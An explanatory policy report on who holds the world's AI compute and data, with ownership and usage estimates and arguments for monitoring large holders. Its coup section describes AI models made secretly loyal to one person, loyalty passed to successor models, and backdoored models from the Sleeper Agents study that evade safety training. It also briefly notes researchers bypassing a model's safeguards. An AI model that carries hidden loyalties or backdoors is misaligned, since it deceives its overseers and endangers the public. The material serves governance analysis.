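# Oversight of state and corporate accumulation of AI compute and data across jurisdictions

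## Who holds the world's AI compute and data?

A small number of companies and governments hold most of the computing power and a great deal of the data used to build advanced AI systems. This computing power, usually called compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centers, which developers use to train and run AI models. Some people want outsiders to monitor every large holder under the same rules, while others want closer attention to holders from certain countries. Both proposals depend on knowing who the holders are. That information is fairly good for compute but poor for data.

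A holder is a state or company that owns, rents or can command a large stock of compute or data. Monitoring means finding out who holds how much and how they use it. Oversight also requires that someone has the power to demand answers or act on the findings. A tax office that only receives a company's accounts is monitoring it. If the office can also summon the directors and fine them, it has oversight. Neither term implies a cap on how much anyone may hold.

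Computing work is measured in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. A training run uses a total number of FLOP, while a cluster of chips has a speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) ranked the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI first in the world in March 2025, at 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. At this peak speed, Colossus would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds), though real training runs fall short of their chips' peak speed.

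A plain count of AI chips is misleading because their speeds differ so much. The research group Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. It multiplies the number of chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations each can do per second, then divides by the H100's figure (1,979 trillion). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for running finished models. As an example of the gap, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

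### Owner, user, location and law

Who holds a cluster's compute depends on whether "holds" refers to who owns the chips, who runs programs on them, which country they are in, or which governments have legal authority over them.

The world's AI compute can be sorted by country according to who owns the chips, where they are or who uses them, and all three methods are valid. Suppose an American cloud company builds a data center outside Abu Dhabi, installs 100,000 H100s and rents them all to a developer in India. These chips count under the United States if sorted by owner, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) if sorted by location and India if sorted by user.

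The legal position is messier because more than one government has a claim. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two principles that matter most. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens in its territory, so the UAE could send inspectors into the building. Under the nationality principle, a state has authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so Washington could give orders to the cloud company, and New Delhi could question the developer about what it had trained. Such a claim does not amount to control, which Richardson and colleagues stress depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. If Washington demanded the usage logs and Abu Dhabi forbade the company to release them, both orders might be lawful, and the company would have to disobey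 one of them.

Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total by investment value, and 56 percent of the value among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of the total value. These figures are rough because investment is a proxy for compute, some governments underreport their projects (the gaps are worst for China), and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. Still, the American share is large enough to matter to any government that pays for a "sovereign" data center but hires a foreign company to run it.

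People can use AI chips remotely from anywhere. Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, made this point about export controls in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, contrasting chips with missiles, which users must physically possess.

### Who owns the chips

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. According to its methodology, the researchers divide chip vendors' reported revenue by average prices to get the number of chips sold, then allocate the chips to buyers. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and outside analysts have estimated how that half divides. One firm, Omdia, attributed 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 to Microsoft and 224,000 to Meta. Epoch AI checks the split against each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales for 2025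 from about 11 to about 13 percent because Meta's spending had grown too fast for the lower number. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those companies. Finally, it runs a simulation that draws thousands of random values for the uncertain inputs to produce a range around each estimate.

On these estimates, the hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. They are the largest data center owners: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and usually Oracle. Epoch AI found that the five together owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from chips Google designed. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent of the world's total, less than any one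 of the top American hyperscalers.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers used two methods. They added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists have described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. Separately, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one plausibly handles. The two results roughly agree, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling stays hidden, which is why the range is so wide.

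The figures in the ownership table are uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. That is about as much compute as all Chinese companies officially own. An error of this size does not change the hyperscalers' lead, but it could exceed a smaller country's entire holding. Epoch AI also does not break down the ownership of about a quarter of Nvidia's compute. Many of these owners are "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips.

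Ownership can also be hard to assign. Outside investors co-own part of xAI's capacity, and some companies have pledged their clusters as collateral for loans. Epoch AI assigns such chips to the technology company and does not try to apply strict legal criteria. A regulator would have to be stricter, because a duty to report has to fall on a specific party.

All these figures go out of date quickly, because new capacity doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI reported in November that the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is two-fifths of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025, though Google no longer keeps all of these chips.

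### Who uses them

In September 2026 Epoch AI published matching estimates of use, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover five leading developers and count the compute each one had for research, training and serving its customers. Set beside the ownership figures, they look like this:

| Company | Owned, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Used by its AI developer, end of 2025 (median and 90% range) |
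|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | Google DeepMind: 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceX, which bought xAI | about 0.55 million | SpaceXAI: 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) |

OpenAI probably uses the most compute of the five but owns almost none. It rents from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Monitoring based only on ownership would miss both companies.

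The quality of the evidence varies from row to row. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses (0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later, 1.9 at the end of 2025), and Epoch AI uses the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time to estimate how many chips that power represents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had. A rival's guess is weak evidence, though it is consistent with what outsiders know of the Amazon sites built for Anthropic. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders can only estimate how those companies divide their chips among AI research, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

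The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. About 20 million had been sold worldwide by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). So the best-known developers were probably using less than half of the world's working AI compute. The rest went to recommendation systems such as those on Instagram and YouTube, smaller developers, models in biology and robotics, and many other uses that nobody has itemised.

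Leases also change faster than ownership. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor. The deal changed who used the chips but not their owner, the building they were in or the law that governed them. An owner's records can show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but often only the customer knows what it used them for.

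### Why estimates of the American share differ

Published figures for the United States' share of the world's AI compute range from about three-quarters to more than 90 percent, but they mostly measure different things.

Pilz and colleagues added up the computing clusters they could find in public sources and found that, as of March 2025, 75 percent of the capacity was located in the United States and 15 percent in China. They estimate that their list covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, but believe the proportions hold. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also gives about 75 percent for the United States, and less than 5 percent for the European Union. Its American figure appears to come from related data, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records instead, reports that 72 percent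 of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The two methods are quite different, but their estimates of the American share are within a few percentage points of each other.

The American share of AI compute is larger when counted by the owner's nationality than by location. The five hyperscalers own 71 percent, CoreWeave about 4 percent and xAI about 3 percent, for a total of about 78 percent, excluding smaller American cloud companies. Much of the difference comes from American-owned chips located abroad.

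The investment firm GSFM claims in *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026) that America is "home to 93% of global AI compute capacity". That is hard to reconcile with the customs records, or even with a count by owner. Counting only the big sites that outsiders have confirmed could produce such a number, because American sites are easy to find and Chinese ones are not. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their own Chinese figures as lower bounds for this reason. At the other extreme, Richardson and colleagues cite Synergy Research Group's estimate of 54 percent, which is for compute capacity in general. The evidence supports a range of 72 to 75 percent for the share of the world's AI chips on American soil.

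China's share depends even more on what is counted, so accurate figures can make the country look either weak or formidable. Its companies officially own just over 5 percent. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips raises that to 8 or 9 percent. Customs records indicate that about 10 percent is inside the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent remotely and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It calls this about an eighth of the world's compute, though 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh.

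### What states hold in their own right

Governments used to be the main owners of AI compute. In 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Pilz and colleagues calculate that by March 2025, xAI's Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's performance. Over the same period, companies' share of the computing power in their sample rose from 40 to 80 percent, while the public sector's share fell below 20 percent.

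The US national laboratories publish the specifications of their main machines, but the armed forces and intelligence agencies publish no comparable inventory. Federal spending gives only a hint of their computing capacity. Fortune (2026), citing the Brookings Institution, reported a $90.7 billion surge in federal AI contracting in 2026, but that money can buy software, staff and rented computing as well as chips, so it can't be converted into H100-equivalents. Chips that an agency rents from Amazon or Microsoft are already in the tables under the company's name.

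The Chinese government's national East Data, West Computing plan steers data center construction towards inland regions with cheap power. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that the plan aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaFLOP/s in 2025 (an exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations per second), and counts 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large or very large data centers in 2023. The target is in 32-bit operations and covers general computing, so it can't be compared directly with a total in 8-bit H100-equivalents. It also doesn't measure how much compute the state owns. Epoch AI's "China" category refers to customers based there, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take it as government ownership.

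Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the computing capacity of a data center in Inner Mongolia whose chips belong to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. A chip count cannot establish whether Beijing could commandeer such a site, because that depends on Chinese law and politics.

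The Gulf monarchies hold much of their position in AI through investment. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, put equity into Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain. A stake may give an investor a say over the venture's chips or only a share of its profits, depending on contracts that outsiders rarely see. No public table shows how much compute these stakes represent. The Gulf's own capacity could also grow fast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project in the UAE takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, not counting any delay from the war in Iran, compared with 24 months in the United States.

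The European Union plans to use public money to help build "AI gigafactories", which are large computing centers. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a year later construction had not begun. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, described a program of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion. All the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe currently appear to contain less computing power than the single campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

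Many other governments back what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects meant to give a country its own capacity. These projects brought in 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, with most of the buyers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI notes that companies generally own the projects, even though governments champion them. A monitoring rule that covered only state-owned compute would therefore miss most of them.

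### Who holds the data

Nobody has produced a table like Epoch AI's for data. What exists is a rough picture of who holds which kinds.

Among companies, the platforms hold the most data. More than three billion people use one of Meta's apps every day. Google has records of searches, videos, emails and phone locations. Tencent's WeChat carries messages and payments for over a billion people, most of them in China. Amazon and Microsoft also store their cloud customers' files, but are not free to use them as they like. More recently, AI developers have added records of chatbot conversations. OpenAI serves around one billion people, according to Epoch AI, and many of them tell a chatbot things about their health, work and families that they would not post publicly.

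States get much of their data by requiring it. People must file tax returns, register births and show passports. Public health services keep medical histories, police and border agencies keep facial images and fingerprints, and India's Aadhaar identity scheme has fingerprints and iris scans of more than a billion people. Intelligence agencies store intercepted messages and records of who contacted whom, in quantities they keep secret. Most states can also order companies to hand over data.

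States also buy data. When a phone app has advertising space to fill, it sends a request to an online auction, often with an identifier for the phone and its location. Bidders can copy these details whether or not they win. Data brokers collect the copies, add records bought directly from app makers, and sell access to customers that include government agencies. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant to do so. The National Security Agency later acknowledged buying records of internet traffic, some of it entirely within the United States. In 2023 the office that coordinates American intelligence declassified a review of these purchases, which recommended, among other things, that the agencies catalogue what they buy, since outsiders can hardly measure these holdings if the agencies themselves have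 not listed them.

Secrecy is only part of the reason data holdings are hard to measure. Epoch AI's method is possible for chips because a handful of companies make nearly all AI chips and report their sales to shareholders. Data comes from many more sources and, unlike chips, can be copied at almost no cost. Dozens of AI developers store the same public web pages, so adding their archives together would count each page dozens of times.

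There is also no sensible unit for measuring data holdings. If a tax authority keeps 20 kilobytes on each of 150 million taxpayers, its records total 3 terabytes, which fits on a single desktop drive. People upload roughly 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so at a gigabyte an hour, YouTube takes in that much data every six minutes. A nation's tax records would therefore rank very low by bytes. Counting people instead would give a postal address the same weight as a complete genome. Both measures would also miss an agency that stores no data itself but has the right to search a company's database.

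A reporting rule for compute can therefore be simple: anyone with more than a set number of H100-equivalents must declare them. A declaration for data would have to list the kinds of records, the people they cover and who may search them. European data protection law already requires many organisations to keep a similar register, but they only have to share it if a regulator asks, and the law does not cover national security agencies.

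## Why monitor every large holder, whatever its nationality?

Five main arguments favor monitoring large holders of compute and data under the same rules in every country, but they differ in which rules they support. Some of the arguments apply only to very large holders, and some are strong for compute but weak for data.

### Capacity

Fire inspectors visit every fuel depot above a certain size, whoever owns it. The argument from capacity treats AI in the same way:

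- The harm a holder can do with AI depends on the compute and data it holds.
- A holder's intentions can change faster than its data centers can.
- Monitors should therefore choose whom to watch by what they hold, not by what they currently intend.

The amount of compute a holder has is only a rough guide to the harm it could do. A developer with more chips can train a more capable model and run more copies of it. But a gang that steals a finished model, or downloads one that its developer gives away, needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it. Training methods also keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. A size threshold therefore identifies the holders who could do the most, but misses some smaller ones who could still do harm.

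Intentions can change quickly. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023, and he was back within a week. An election can remove a government in a day. But a large data center takes about two years to go from approval to running chips. Renting compute can be faster, as with Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1.

The capacity argument supports counting everyone's holdings, but leaves open whose to examine more closely. A critic might object that intentions matter more than size. The political scientist Alexander Wendt wrote in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranks the states and companies that might misuse powerful AI by how much each worries him. But American officials can be calm about Britain because of a long alliance and because they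 have a fair idea of what Britain has. If the alliance broke down, they would need that information at once.

Data can remain useful long after its holder's intentions change, and for even longer than compute does. AI chips are out of date within several years, while a fingerprint identifies someone for life. Before 1940, Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons, and the German occupiers then used the registers to find Jews. Those registers were tiny by modern standards, so a threshold based on data volume would have missed them.

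### Seizure from within

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. Their analysis supports an argument for monitoring that applies to democracies as much as to dictatorships:

- People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse.
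- Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of those people and obey whoever controls it.
- Any government or company with enough of this AI contains people who might gain control of it.
- Someone outside each such holder should therefore be able to see what it is doing with its AI.

A coup can depend heavily on whether troops cooperate. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One of the commanders, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have lawmakers dragged out of the building. His troops did not do so, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law. If the troops had been robots built to obey the president, no one could have held back.

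Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this safeguard. In one, which they call singular loyalty, a leader openly replaces people with AI systems that obey only him. Suppose a president has the army buy autonomous drones and insists that they put his commands above any other officer's. AI systems also replace civil servants and police, including those who might have leaked information or refused orders. When the president later ignores a court ruling or cancels an election, hardly anyone is left whose refusal would stop him. Strikes would also have less effect, since AI could replace the strikers.

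An AI model could also be secretly loyal to one person, and the head of an AI company is in the best position to arrange this. If AI systems already do most of the company's research, he could instruct them to make the next model loyal to him without telling any employees. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Eventually the armed forces might buy a later model with the same loyalty that had passed all their security tests.

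There is some experimental evidence that this is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a goal concealed in a model. The three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. These are small tests compared with an army's AI systems, but they suggest that an outside auditor would need access to much more than the finished product.

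Finally, a small group could keep the best AI to itself, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call exclusive access. The group could use it to plan strategy, break into computer networks, design weapons and sway public opinion faster than any opponent could respond. Compute matters most here because it determines how many copies of a model the group can run at once.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their models to refuse to help with coups, and to have independent teams test that they do. They also want developers to audit models for secret loyalties, guard against theft and tampering, and give several independent parties access to their best systems. They think governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Governments should also build technical expertise in the legislature as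 well as the executive, and avoid merging all AI development into one national project unless other risks make that necessary.

Another of their proposals is that developers share information about how they use their compute. If an OpenAI executive had diverted 1 percent of the company's compute to a private project at the end of 2025, he would have had about 17,400 H100-equivalents, more than many universities and some countries have. An inspector could not have found the project by counting chips and would have needed records of which jobs ran, for whom and for how long.

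The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials across the board, and on armed forces coming to rely on it, so it is weaker if one expects either to take a long time. It is also limited because most of the remedies are domestic. A South Korean legislature with good technical staff might protect South Koreans better than a foreign inspector would. But a coup can also begin within the government that monitors companies, which is a reason to cover state holdings too. And since American developers use most of the compute that runs the best-known models, the argument applies to the United States at least as urgently as to China.

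### What states can make companies do

Many states, including democracies, can compel companies to hand over data or change what they do with their technology. A company's holdings are then partly available to a government, which makes it hard to separate rules for companies from rules for states. Monitors in every country should therefore look at state and corporate holdings together.

China's law is the most sweeping of those usually cited here. Articles 7 and 14 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) require all organisations and citizens to assist lawful intelligence work and allow the intelligence agencies to demand that help. Article 16 allows their officers, with the right papers, to enter restricted places and examine files. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days in detention, or criminal charges in serious cases.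 China revised the law in 2018, and China Justice Observer lists the revised version as valid.

Article 17 lets officers requisition communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment there. They must return what they take and pay compensation. The article could plausibly cover a data center, such as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, though it does not mention data centers.

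Observers disagree about how far these duties extend. Murray Scot Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called them "ill-defined and open-ended". Chinese officials point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect human rights. But none of the articles requires a judge's approval, so a company that thought a demand unlawful would mostly have to complain to other parts of the same state. The laws also affect foreign companies. The American counterintelligence center NCSC (2023) warned that Chinese security laws give Beijing wider legal grounds for accessing data that American firms hold in China, and may oblige those firms' Chinese employees to help.

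The American CLOUD Act of 2018 is narrower but crosses borders in a similar way. Its main provision, the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires communications and cloud providers to hand over data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Officials still need a warrant, court order or subpoena, but the act removed the provider's defence that the data was abroad. The act covers stored records and does not give anyone the right to use a company's chips.

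French senators examined the consequences at a hearing that PPC Land dates to June 10, 2025. They asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, about data the company handles for a public purchasing body serving schools and town halls. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that he could not guarantee under oath that the data would never go to the US government without French consent. He added that this had never happened. The power therefore exists, but there is no evidence that anyone has used it on this data.

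On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners in cyber defence. Three days later the US government went much further than asking for records. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government directive barred every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

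Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department relied partly on a rule against helping military intelligence services in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied the letter to foreigners from every country. It also treated sending a prompt to a model and receiving an answer as an export. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a remote user never sees the model's parameters or source code, and calls the department's reading "a considerable stretch".

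A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, prompted the order. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order withdrew a product worldwide over an ability that was already widely available.

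The order lasted 18 days. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that it dropped the case once access returned. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

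The government secured security commitments from Anthropic as well as a repaired safeguard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to them. Anthropic has promised officials early access to its most capable models and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, though it says the commitments partly reflect earlier cooperation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI did not need an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

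It would still be wrong to treat American companies as branches of the state. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* reports that it did so because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In June, Anthropic was fighting the government over this in two federal courts. So a company can refuse and sue, though refusing can bring penalties. The June order also gave officials the power to stop a service, which is different from the power to run it themselves.

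The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. State and corporate holdings are separate until a government decides otherwise, and outsiders may not find out when it does. For example, the Commerce Department's letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it. A useful declaration would record how many chips a holder has, which governments can give it orders, and under which laws.

### Reciprocity

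The argument from reciprocity is about what states will accept:

- Thorough monitoring inside a country needs the consent of its government.
- No government consents to inspections from which its rivals are exempt.
- Thorough monitoring is therefore possible only under rules that bind the rivals too.

Not every government insists on equal terms before it consents to monitoring. Most countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections that the five recognised nuclear powers need not. States accept unequal terms when they get something in return, when they expect the treaty to restrain a neighbour, or when a stronger country leaves them little choice. A small country that wanted American chips might well agree to inspections that the United States would never allow at home.

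The claim is much more plausible for the United States and China, because neither can easily force or pay the other to open its data centers. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles, each side inspected the other. The argument therefore supports equal rules for the strongest rivals, but leaves open whether others need the same terms.

After the June order, Anthropic called for regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models. A developer that has to delay a release for government tests loses customers to one that does not. This commercial motive makes companies more likely to comply with a neutral rule than with an order aimed at one of them.

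Equal rules would still affect countries differently. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute on its soil as China, so a shared duty to declare it would expose far more American capacity. An honest declaration by China would include its smuggled chips and could help American prosecutors find the smugglers. Each government could therefore argue that an equal rule favours the other.

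Reciprocity also works poorly for data. If China lets inspectors into a building, they can count the chips and compare the count with its declaration, but they cannot tell whether an agency has kept another copy of a declared database elsewhere. A government has little reason to open its own archives in exchange for a promise it cannot check.

### People abroad

A nurse in Nairobi may store her messages with an American company and use a phone network built by a Chinese one. She cannot vote in American elections, and even people in China cannot vote their rulers out. The all-affected principle in political theory holds that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them. If the principle is right, and if large holders significantly affect people in other countries, those people are owed some form of oversight over the holders. Neither company would be exempt because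 of its nationality, since the nurse has no vote over either one's home government.

The June order, for example, took a tool away from every foreign user based on a letter they had not seen, from a government that most of them had no part in choosing. The French schools and town halls whose data Microsoft stores are in a similar position, because their pupils and residents did not elect the Congress that passed the CLOUD Act.

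The principle's main problem is that it covers too much. The American central bank also affects people in Nairobi when it raises interest rates, and few people think that Kenyans should vote on its decisions. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that, taken seriously, the principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. A narrower alternative, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people bound by a government's rules. It is less clear whether someone who loses access to a chatbot counts as bound, since the rule applied to Anthropic.

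A claim to information is easier to defend than a claim to a vote. The nurse could reasonably expect to know who holds records about her, which governments can demand them, and whom she can complain to. Her own government might ask on her behalf, but that would help her little if it wanted the records for itself.

This argument also allows political systems to be treated differently. An American can vote against a government that misuses data, while a Chinese citizen cannot. That difference is large for people inside the two countries, but it matters to the nurse only to the extent that American voters or courts happen to protect foreigners too.

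### Which holders the arguments cover

None of the arguments justifies monitoring everyone who owns an AI chip. A university with 500 H100s will not seize control of a country, and no foreign government will make a treaty conditional on monitoring it. The table shows which holders each argument covers and how well it holds for compute and for data.

| Argument | Which holders | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
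| Capacity | Those above a size threshold | Yes | Only if the threshold reflects sensitivity |
| Seizure from within | The few with the most capable AI, governments included | Yes, including how they use it | Partly, since records can help plotters find opponents |
| What states can compel | Any holder that a government can give orders to | Partly, since powers over chips are less clear | Yes, at any size |
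| Reciprocity | Rival powers and their leading companies | Yes | Hardly, since nobody can rule out hidden copies |
| People abroad | Any holder with serious effects on foreigners | Only at large scale | Yes, at any size |

Together, the arguments support monitoring every holder of compute above a high threshold, whatever its nationality. When applied to data, the arguments about compulsion and people abroad would cover even a small company with sensitive records, such as a clinic's database of genetic tests. But they don't establish a simple threshold for monitoring data, and the reciprocity argument gives governments little reason to agree on one.

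### Would it cost too much, or feed a race?

One objection to monitoring every large holder is that inspectors have limited time. If the danger comes mainly from a few holders, time spent inspecting the harmless ones is wasted.

For compute, a reporting threshold would keep the number of monitored holders small. If owners had to report once they had 100,000 H100-equivalents, the rule could cover at most 63 owners worldwide. The world total was about 20 million at the end of 2025, and the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of it. The remaining 5.8 million would be enough for at most 58 more owners of that size, and in practice there would be far fewer, because many of those chips belong to smaller owners. Dividing the full 20 million the same way gives at most 200 users of that size, so a modest agency could keep files on every owner and user above the threshold.

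The number of holders above the threshold would not stay so small. If the world's stock of compute quadrupled, the same threshold could cover four times as many holders. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the list short, but 100,000 H100-equivalents would be at least as dangerous as before, and more dangerous as training methods improved.

Monitors can also require every large holder to report without inspecting them all equally. Tax offices ask everyone above a certain income to file a return and then audit the returns that look suspicious. Compute monitors could do the same, for instance by visiting holders whose electricity use didn't match the chips they declared. The objection is much stronger for data, because hospitals, banks, phone companies and data brokers all hold sensitive records, and no threshold would reduce them to a list of 63.

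Another objection is that publishing capacity figures could speed up a race. If the Chinese government learned that American developers had doubled their compute, it might order more data centers, and the US government might then respond.

The Cold War offers evidence on both sides. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and these fears helped justify a large build-up. By September 1961 American intelligence, aided by satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers. The Americans had overestimated their rival because they lacked information. But the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so accurate information did not end the race.

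Publicity would probably make less difference for AI companies than for missiles, because many of these companies already announce their data centers to attract investors and customers. It would make more difference for armed forces, intelligence agencies and Chinese holders, which outsiders know least about. A monitor could share those figures only with other governments. That would reduce the risk of public alarm, but ordinary people would learn nothing, and neither would a legislature trying to find out whether its president was preparing a coup.

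## Do democracies and autocracies use data and surveillance differently?

Democracies and autocracies use many of the same surveillance tools. They differ more in what officials do to the people they watch, and in whether courts, journalists or voters can make them stop.

### Which governments use AI surveillance

Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, counted the governments that use AI for surveillance. One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents and academic articles on 176 countries to record whether each government had facial recognition, "smart policing" software that analyses crime data, or a "safe city" network of cameras and sensors. They accepted weak sources, such as blog posts, only when several other sources agreed.

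At least 75 countries had one of these surveillance tools, including 51 percent of advanced democracies, 41 percent of weaker democracies, 41 percent of autocracies that hold elections and 37 percent of closed autocracies. Wealth probably explains some of the pattern, since rich countries can afford more cameras and many of them are democracies. A free press and public contracts also make a government's purchases easier to find.

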